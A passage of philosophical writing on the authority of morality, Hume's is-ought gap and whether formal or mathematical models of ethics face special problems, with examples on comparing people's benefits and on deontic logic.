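Sterelny and Fraser make only a modest claim about the authority of morality. They borrow the word "ballistic" from Daniel Dennett for commitments that we don't reconsider case by case. Tanya, for example, keeps her promise without calculating whether doing so will benefit her, and she feels bound by it even when she would rather not. They say that this neither explains what moral authority is nor explains it away as an illusion. Their description seems accurate, but it would fit equally well a member of a criminal gang who feels bound by its code of revenge.

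### Are these problems special to mathematics?

Hume's and Moore's arguments weren't about mathematical models, and they apply equally to explanations in prose. A historian can explain how a village came to share its fish without showing that the villagers ought to share, and a psychologist can find that people everywhere condemn cruelty without showing that cruelty is wrong. Hume also reached his conclusion about powerless creatures without assigning any payoffs.

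Comparing benefits to different people is difficult even without mathematics. Suppose Ann wants the town to build a pool and Ben wants a library. A councillor who says the library would do more good is comparing Ben's benefit with Ann's, and she may have no better grounds for this than someone who assigns numbers to the benefits. But numbers make the difficulty easier to overlook. If we know only what Ann and Ben want, we are unlikely to think we have established which plan is better, whereas once the benefits have numbers, it is natural to add them up. Numbers also make the comparison easier to question, because a reader can ask where they came from, while the councillor may not know what she is assuming.

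Hume's gap is between descriptions and moral conclusions, so it doesn't affect formal theories that start from moral premises. A reasons structure can include the premise that violating someone's rights counts against an act, and a deontic logic can start from the premise that Jones ought to help his neighbours. The logic can then show what else Jones ought to do, but it can't justify the premise that he ought to help them.
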